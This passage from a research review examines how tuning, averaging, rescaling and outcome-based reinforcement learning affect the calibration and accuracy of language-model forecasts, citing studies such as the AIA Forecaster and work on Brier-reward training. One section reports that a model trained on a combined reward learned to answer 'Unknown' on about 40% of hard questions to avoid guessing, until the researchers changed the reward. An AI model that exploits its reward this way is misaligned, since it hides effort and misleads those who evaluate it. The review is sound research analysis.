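The crowd of models beat its typical member, since the 12 models averaged about 0.23 individually. But GPT-4 scored 0.15 on its own, so combining it with weaker models may have reduced accuracy. The study had only 31 questions, too few to establish whether the crowd was better or worse than most of its members.

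The models also leaned towards "Yes". Their average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. Averaging cannot remove a lean that most models share. The evidence for this lean is only suggestive, because the gap is 12 percentage points and chance would typically move the share of events that happened by 8 or 9, even if every forecast had given the correct probability.

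The sample is too small to support a strong claim that the model and human crowds are equally accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in Brier scores, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.07 in the models' favour to 0.09 in the humans' favour. In an equivalence test, Schoenegger and colleagues found that the two crowds were equally accurate to within 0.081, a margin they acknowledge is wide. Always forecasting 50% would have scored only 0.06 worse than the human crowd, which is also within that margin.

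### Rescaling step by step

Most rescaling methods work on the log-odds of a forecast. Platt scaling, in the form that forecasters usually use, has three steps:

1. Convert the forecast p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
2. Multiply the log-odds by a number a, then add a number c.
3. Convert the result back to a probability.

The user chooses a and c to minimise the log loss on earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known. Temperature scaling is the special case in which c is zero and a is 1/T. The temperature of 2.5 that corrected Anthropic's RLHF model therefore corresponds to a multiplier of 0.4, which moves forecasts towards 50%. Multipliers above 1 move forecasts away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing.

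Suppose a model forecasts 65% for a group of events and 80% of them happen. The log-odds of 65% are 0.619 and those of 80% are 1.386, so multiplying the forecast's log-odds by 1.386/0.619, or about 2.24, corrects it. The correction improves the expected Brier score on these events from 0.1825 to 0.16. The same multiplier turns 35% into 20% and 55% into 61%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

The multiplier also turns 90% into 99.3%. If events the model forecast at 90% already happened 90% of the time, the expected Brier score on those events would get slightly worse, from 0.090 to 0.099, and the expected log score much worse, from 0.33 to 0.50. A single multiplier works only if the model understates its log-odds by about the same factor across all its forecasts.

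Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by the same number and adds the same constant to each. If the multiplier is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order and the AUC does not change, as with temperature scaling. Averaging can improve the order by reducing noise that may have put some forecasts in the wrong order.

### Why averages are often too cautious

The average of several forecasts can be too close to 50% even when each forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two analysts start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, someone who had both would multiply the odds, giving 49 to 9, or about 84%. The average of the two forecasts is only 70%, and multiplying its log-odds by 2 corrects it.

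If both analysts had read the same article, 70% would already be right and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident. The best multiplier for an average therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem within a single forecast, where a model finds the same fact by several routes and counts it as new evidence each time. The paper's system discards chains of evidence that overlap too much before combining the rest.

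Extremizing an average of chat-model forecasts with a multiplier above 1 may help because tuning made the models hedge, or because averaging did not combine their evidence. This makes it difficult to interpret extremizing as a repair for tuning.

### The AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster, which the investment firm Bridgewater described in November 2025, uses both averaging and extremizing. Its standard version is built on OpenAI's o3, a chat model trained to reason, and works as follows.

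1. Ten copies of the model research the question separately. Each chooses its own news searches and gives a probability.
2. A supervisor, which is also a language model, looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the average only if it reports high confidence in the change.
3. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of the result by √3, about 1.73, with no shift.

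Alur and colleagues took the multiplier from earlier theoretical work so that it wouldn't be tailored to their test questions. It raises a 60% forecast to 67% and an 85% forecast to 95%.

The table shows how the Brier score changed on 498 questions from ForecastBench.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Ten runs with the supervisor | 0.1125 |
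| Full system, with the multiplier | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

According to the variance formula, averaging ten runs gives 90% of the possible gain, so averaging an unlimited number would lower the score only to about 0.1135. Most of the remaining error is common to all the runs or comes from chance.

The supervisor's extra searches seem to matter. When a language model combined the ten forecasts without new searches, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, partly because it gave too much weight to outliers. Schoenegger and colleagues found something similar when they showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and asked them to revise their forecasts. The revisions improved accuracy, but simply averaging the model's forecast with the human median improved it more.

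The multiplier improved the score by about 0.005, slightly more than averaging did. It moved the system from just behind the superforecasters to just ahead of them, although that lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). When Alur and colleagues instead fitted the correction to an older set of questions, the gain was smaller, with a score of 0.1104.

On the 76 questions that came from prediction markets, the system scored 0.0753, against 0.0740 for the superforecasters and 0.0965 for the market price. The system's input included that price, and without it the system scored about 0.085. On a harder set of 1,610 forecasts about heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.1258 and the market 0.1106. Averaging the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, gave a score of 0.106. This was better than either alone, which suggests that their errors were partly independent.

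These tests used past events, so the searches could have revealed some outcomes. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed outcomes, and dropping every suspicious result barely changed the score. They also tested the system on live markets. On the 64 that closed in time, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, a difference too small to be reliable with so few questions.

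### The claim that RLHF causes hedging

Alur and colleagues say that language models hedge towards 50%, probably because of RLHF, but they did not test this explanation. In an appendix, they compare what they call "base models", but these are tuned models, such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they used in place of o3 in the same system.

Their two examples of hedging are also weak. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, after estimating that such indexes had risen in about 61% of past months. The index rose, but 60% was a reasonable forecast. In the other, o3 gave a swimming record a 98% chance of surviving, then cut this to 97% to allow for unknown risks. This is hedging, but it added less than 0.001 to the Brier score on that question.

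The need for a multiplier above 1 is better evidence of caution, but superforecasters need one too. The multiplier that most improved the superforecasters' median was 1.72. Superforecasters are people, so a benefit from extremizing isn't by itself a sign of RLHF. The AIA Forecaster uses almost the same multiplier, but the best one for it was 2.27. The higher figure might reflect additional hedging by the model, but Alur and colleagues give no margin of error for either estimate.

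One of their results is also hard to explain by hedging. On the 64 live markets, the system scored 0.361 when it could not search for news. A system that hedged towards 50% would have scored close to 0.25, so this one must have made many confident mistakes. The multiplier may have contributed by making forecasts on the wrong side of 50% more extreme.

Rescaling did not help in a later test with a newer model. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a news search on nearly 1,600 ForecastBench questions. Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 6.6%, but Platt scaling made it 1.7% worse. The model, search system and questions all differed from those in the first test, so it is unclear which changed the result.

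Rescaling also made related forecasts less consistent with one another. If a model gives three candidates 50%, 30% and 20%, multiplying the log-odds by √3 changes these to 50%, 19% and 8%, which add up to only 77%. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, Platt scaling increased inconsistencies of this kind by 28%, while averaging reduced them by 42%.

### Corrections that depend on the question

Ordinary Platt scaling adjusts every 65% forecast by the same amount, whatever the topic. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a version that adds a separate shift for each of ForecastBench's nine question sources. The model in that system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of data series. The separate shifts can also change how forecasts from different sources rank against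 each other, which ordinary Platt scaling cannot do.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, go further by making the correction depend on the wording of the question. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model, with one billion parameters, that takes the question and a chat model's stated forecast and produces a distribution over possible probabilities. The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread measures the calibrator's uncertainty. If a chat model gives 60% on two questions, the calibrator can raise one forecast and lower the other.

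The researchers trained it on 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The training rewarded it for predicting the outcomes and for matching the spread of human forecasts, or of market prices over time. The table gives results for two chat models on 1,614 later questions. Dai and colleagues used a version of Platt scaling that works on the probability instead of its log-odds.

| Chat model | Forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
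|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | As stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| | Average of three | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.736 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| | Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-32B | As stated | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.661 |
| | Average of ten | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.700 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.661 |
| | Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.686 |

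Platt scaling greatly reduced the calibration error but could not change the AUC. Averaging raised the AUC but left most of the calibration error. The calibrator improved both, though for Qwen3-32B it raised the AUC less than averaging did.

The stated forecasts in this test were overconfident, the opposite of the hedging that Alur and colleagues describe. Much of the correction may simply have adjusted for the fact that most events in the data do not happen. In the test set, 83% of questions resolved "No", so a constant forecast of 17% would have scored 0.141, better than either chat model's stated forecasts.

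A correction learned this way may fail on questions with a different mix of outcomes. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, Platt scaling worsened Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.251. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator still improved the score, from 0.238 to 0.228.

When Dai and colleagues gave the calibrator only the question, without the chat model's forecast, its AUC was 0.650, about the same as that of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's stated forecasts (0.655). The calibrator therefore makes its own forecast as well as correcting the chat model's, and some of its benefit comes from combining the two. Its higher AUC does not show that it recovered knowledge hidden in the chat model's forecast.

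### Token probabilities on real events

Dai and colleagues also compared stated forecasts with token probabilities on the same events. They had chat models reason about each question and then answer "Yes" or "No", and took the probability of "Yes" as the forecast. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the token probabilities scored 0.265, worse than always saying 50%, while the stated forecasts scored 0.157. Nearly all the token probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. A model that gave only 0% or 100% and was right as often as this one would have scored 0.274.

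But the extreme token probabilities separated likely from unlikely events about as well as the stated probabilities did (AUC 0.656 and 0.655), so rescaling them might have removed much of the difference. Dai and colleagues did not report rescaled token probabilities. They attribute the extreme values to the reasoning, which commits the model to one answer before it writes "Yes" or "No". The result therefore cannot show how much tuning contributed.

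### Repair or general improvement

The evidence suggests that averaging and rescaling improve forecasts in general and may also repair some damage from tuning. Averaging reduces noise from any source, and extremizing helped superforecasters as well as the AIA Forecaster. Tuned models also erred in different directions. The AIA Forecaster's forecasts were not extreme enough, the models Dai and colleagues tested were overconfident, and rescaling made GPT-5.1's forecasts worse. These results would be more alike if RLHF always caused hedging.

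None of these studies used a base model as a control. Dai and colleagues could have done so, since they tested the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B and Meta has also released the base version. The matched test outlined earlier could serve as the control if researchers also fitted a separate correction to each version on one set of questions and scored both corrected versions on another set.

That test should compare averages as well as single forecasts. Tuning tends to make a model's samples more alike, so averaging them removes less noise. Suppose a base model's errors have a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.2, while its chat version's have a variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.9. A single forecast from the chat version has half the expected squared error, 0.02 against 0.04. When ten forecasts are averaged, the base model has the lower error, 0.011 against 0.018. A comparison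 of single forecasts could therefore make tuning look beneficial even when it makes the best available forecast worse.

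## Tuning on resolved outcomes instead of human approval

Averaging and rescaling leave the model itself unchanged. Developers can also train a model further on questions that have since resolved, using the outcomes instead of human ratings to set the reward. This helps identify why preference tuning harms forecasts. Training on outcomes with the same methods should also harm forecasts if the cause is tuning itself, but should improve them if the cause is what raters reward.

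### DPO with the outcome as judge

The most direct test is *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025), which uses DPO, a standard preference-tuning method. The study used 9,800 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket for training and 2,300 that resolved later for testing. It started from two models with 14 billion parameters, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 14B. The second is a version of Qwen2.5 trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's larger R1 model.

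For each training question, each model read summaries of the news and wrote two chains of reasoning that ended in different probabilities. The researchers labelled the forecast closer to the outcome as the better answer and ran DPO on the pairs. As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on the same pairs with the labels randomized, to check whether the models were only learning from the news articles. The table gives Brier scores on the test questions.

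| Model | Before training | Random ranking | Ranking by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

Both outcome-trained models did significantly better than their controls, and neither differed significantly from the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.196. DPO, which developers normally use to produce responses that raters prefer, therefore improved forecasts when the forecasts were ranked by outcomes. Running DPO on random rankings of the models' own forecasts did not harm the models, but this control doesn't prove that tuning is harmless in general, because random rankings give a model nothing consistent to learn.

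The control does not rule out another explanation. A model tuned on real outcomes learns how often Polymarket questions resolve "Yes", which it can't learn from random rankings. Platt scaling fitted to the training questions could have captured some of that without retraining, but Turtel and colleagues did not try it.

Training also made the forecasts more extreme. After training, DeepSeek-R1 14B had near-perfect scores (below 0.05) on 33% of questions, up from 23%, and very bad scores (above 0.5) on 8.5%, up from 7.5%. The gains outweighed the losses on these questions, but further training would probably make the forecasts too extreme, because a ranking doesn't record how large an error was.

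### What each reward pays on a 70% event

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 90% is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, so it wins 70% of their comparisons. A forecast of 100% beats the 70% forecast just as often. Under the DPO formula with β = 0.1, the value the researchers used, a 70% win rate trains the model to multiply the odds of writing "90%" rather than "70%" by nearly 4,800.

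The alternative to tuning on human approval is reinforcement learning with the negative Brier score as the reward. The model reads a question, reasons and states a probability, and the algorithm makes reasoning that led to above-average rewards more likely. The table compares this with a right-or-wrong reward, which is 1 for a forecast on the correct side of 50% and 0 otherwise.

| Stated probability | Average right-or-wrong reward | Average Brier reward | Comparisons won against "70%" |
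|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | −0.22 | 30% |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | – |
| 90% | 0.70 | −0.25 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | 70% |

Only the Brier reward is highest on average at the honest forecast, because the Brier score is a proper score. On a single question, an exaggerated forecast can still get a higher reward. Suppose the honest forecast is 70%. If the event happens, "100%" scores 0 and "70%" scores −0.09. If it doesn't, "100%" scores −1 and "70%" scores −0.49. Because honesty is best only on average, the model needs many questions to learn it.

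The right-or-wrong reward is the same for every forecast above 50%, so it does not stop the stated probability from drifting upwards. It is also the usual reward for training models to reason about mathematics and code.

### Paying for correctness and honesty together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested what happens when a Brier term joins the right-or-wrong reward. Their model chooses an answer as well as stating its confidence q, and it receives

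1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

A Brier reward alone would be easy to exploit here, because the model could give an answer certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. With both terms, if the stated confidence equals the answer's probability p of being right, the average reward is p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets 0.49 on average, one with a 20% chance gets 0.04, and one certain to be wrong gets 0, so the most probable answer gives the highest average reward.

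The log score can't replace the Brier term because it can reward a deliberate mistake more than an honest answer. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake with 0% stated confidence would score zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works with bounded proper scores, such as the Brier score. The problem doesn't arise on a fixed yes-or-no question, because the model can't choose which event it is scored on.

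Qwen2.5-7B trained on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, a test whose answers depend on facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, one or both of the necessary paragraphs were missing, so uncertainty was warranted. The last column shows the average over six other tests, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other tests |
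|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

After training on the right-or-wrong reward, accuracy and ECE add up to 100%, so the model's stated confidence must have been close to 100% on nearly every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means that its confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier term removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

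The two trained models shared a starting point, an algorithm and a set of questions, so comparing them gives the best evidence that the reward matters more than the act of tuning. The only other difference was that the second model also learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, and this explains little of the gap. Without the analysis, its ECE was still only 0.09, and asking the first model for such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

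The right-or-wrong model still had information about uncertainty. The average token probability of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier term, although those probabilities were far too high. A separate classifier trained on its answers brought the ECE down to 0.07. Most of the calibration error could therefore be corrected after training, as with the temperature correction for Anthropic's RLHF model.

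### A proper reward with an improper update

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) replaces DPO's rankings with a reward based on the Brier score. The researchers again started from DeepSeek-R1 14B, trained it on about 10,000 Polymarket questions, and tested it on about 3,300 later ones. They tried several algorithms with this reward and also trained a model with DPO for comparison.

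The starting model had a Brier score of 0.214. ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward, lowered it to 0.197, and DPO lowered it to 0.205. The most popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), lowered it only to 0.210. In a run without safeguards against bad output, 39% of the GRPO model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%.

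GRPO samples several answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division causes the overconfidence.

To see why, suppose the model samples a group of two forecasts, 70% and 90%, for an event with a 70% chance. If the event happens, "90%" scores 0.08 higher than "70%", and if it doesn't, "90%" scores 0.32 lower. On average, "90%" scores 0.04 lower, as it should. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two gaps equal in size. "90%" then gains 70% of the time and loses the same amount 30% of the time, so training favours it. The reward is proper, but the update discards the size of the misses, just as DPO does. Larger groups keep some of that information but are still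 biased in the same direction.

Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell, using a log-score reward based on real experiments. Standard GRPO, which divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group, produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29. Without that division, the ECE was 0.04, accuracy was almost the same (68% against 67%), and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.72. A detail of the training algorithm can therefore make a model badly overconfident even when the reward favors accurate probabilities and doesn't depend on human approval.

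Turtel and colleagues also trained ReMax on a further 100,000 questions that their company's software had generated, but the gain was too small to be statistically significant. The average of seven forecasts from the resulting model had a Brier score of 0.193 and an ECE of 0.042. OpenAI's o1, a much larger reasoning model, had a similar Brier score of 0.197 but an ECE of 0.090. Polymarket's prices were about as well calibrated as the trained model but far more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.162. Training on outcomes had corrected most of the model's calibration error but left a large gap in resolution between the model and the market.

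### Later models

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to Qwen3-32B, with the log score as the reward and a version of GRPO that omits the division. A program wrote 5,120 training questions from news articles, and another language model looked up the outcomes. The table gives results on 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus and 500 more that the program wrote.

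| Forecaster | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: ECE | Generated questions: Brier score | Generated questions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Combining seven forecasts barely helped, so most of the original model's error was not random noise. Training greatly improved the forecasts, but they started out hardly better than always saying 50%. As in the DPO experiment, there was no comparison with simple rescaling, even though an ECE above 0.2 leaves a good deal for rescaling to correct.

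These three papers come from Lightning Rod, a forecasting company that also produces training data, so results from other groups are especially useful evidence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on OpenForesight, their dataset of about 52,000 free-form questions, to produce OpenForecaster 8B.

Chandak and colleagues found that training with the combined reward of Damani and colleagues led the model to avoid guessing on hard questions. It answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero on about 40% of questions. Under that reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, has an expected reward of only 0.0025, compared with zero for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a further reward of 1 for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for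 the same guess to 0.0525. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without any loss of calibration.

On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster 8B had a better Brier-type score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 15 times as many parameters, but GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

In both projects, the researchers chose the news the model would read. In *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues instead trained a model to search for its own evidence. Their agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, can run up to three web searches, read pages and look up data series before it submits a probability. They trained it with a Brier reward on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 later ones.

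The agent scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 with the same tools (0.256), and the other three commercial models scored worse than both. The agent also had the lowest expected calibration error of the models compared, which training had reduced from 0.185 to 0.128.

The paper presents this as beating the frontier, which is too strong. A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be chance, and both scores are worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The researchers made the questions hard by keeping only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but that price itself scored about 0.189. Some of the benefit of training also came from the agent submitting forecasts more reliably, on nearly all questions instead of 79%. The ECE counts only submitted forecasts, so the ECE figures before and after training don't cover quite the same questions.

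### The meaning of "base" in these papers

Most of these papers use "base" to mean the model before the new training, which had usually been through post-training already. The "pretrained baseline" in *Future-as-Label* is Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, and the "untrained base" that Afifi and colleagues used could already follow instructions and call tools. The results show that training on outcomes improves chat and reasoning models, but not that the improved models forecast better than the same models did after pretraining alone.

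The gains do not necessarily come from reversing the effects of preference tuning either. Two of the experiments started with DeepSeek-R1 14B, a pretrained Qwen2.5 model that had supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples but no preference tuning of its own. Training it on outcomes therefore could not have corrected errors caused by raters' judgements of its answers.

Damani and colleagues are the exception, since they started from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B. Before any tuning, its stated confidence was very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.53. Other base models also gave poorly calibrated percentages on exam questions.

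Researchers could find out whether training on outcomes reverses the accuracy lost in earlier tuning by training a pretrained model and its chat version on the same resolved questions. Equal accuracy afterward would mean that any loss had been reversed, while some of it would remain if the chat version were still less accurate.

### Noisy outcomes

An outcome provides much less information than a probability would. In the earlier example of a 70% event, an honest forecaster scores 0.01 higher per question on average than one who says 60%, but the difference on a single question is +0.07 if the event happens and −0.13 if it doesn't. It takes about 340 such questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

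In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured the effect of this noise using school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. A small Qwen model rewarded for coming close to the true answer ended up solving about 75% of the problems. Levy then replaced each answer with a random target of 0 or 100, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100, so an answer of 70 became 100 in 70% of cases. After 512 examples with these targets, the model solved about 65%, slightly fewer than a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

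On real questions from Manifold and Metaculus, Levy's models learned to answer 50% every time. Levy had better results with market prices as the target. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to Polymarket's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But this measures agreement with traders, not accuracy about events, and a market price is still a human judgement, though traders stake money on it.

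The failures are weaker evidence than they first appeared. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says the outcome-based runs used GRPO with the faulty division. That flaw pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%, so it doesn't obviously explain a collapse to 50%. The Polymarket experiments with about 10,000 questions show that models can learn from single outcomes if they see enough of them.

### Leaked answers

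Training on past events works only if the model has no access to their outcomes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that contains later information from outcomes that were already in the pretraining data. Outcomes in the pretraining data are hard to rule out for the Qwen3 models. *Future-as-Label* treats its training events, which begin in July 2024, as later than the model's pretraining data, but Chandak and colleagues point out that Alibaba has published no cut-off date for the models, which it released in April 2025.

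Questions written from news articles can also contain their own answers, as over 40% of those selected for OpenForesight did before the researchers cleaned them. Training on the uncleaned questions made Qwen3-8B's forecasts worse than they were before training, probably because the model learned to look for the answer in the question instead of reasoning about the future.

Strict filters can also leave a forecaster with outdated evidence. In one published run, Afifi and colleagues' agent had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran that month. The filter rejected the pages it tried to open, so it fell back on material about the 2024 election campaign. The agent gave a 20% probability, which was largely a guess given such old evidence, and the meeting didn't happen.

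### Carrying calibration to other questions

Skill at one kind of question transfers poorly to another. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions and found almost no improvement on free-form ones. Training only on free-form questions did not help on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they had to train on a mix of both. The final model's probabilities for an event and its opposite still became less consistent with each other, by 46% on one measure.

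None of these projects trained or tested models on forecasts of quantities, and OpenForesight leaves out numeric answers. It is therefore unknown whether training on outcomes would prevent the runaway epidemic forecasts of the Llama 3.1 instruct models. A reward based on the CRPS would be the natural one to try.

Calibration seems to transfer more widely than forecasting skill. After training on news questions, OpenForecaster 8B was also better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and on two sets of difficult exam questions. On unfamiliar tests, the model Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had less than half the calibration error (ECE) of a counterpart rewarded only for whether its answers were right. But its ECE on those tests was still 0.21, seven times higher than on the kind of questions it was trained on.
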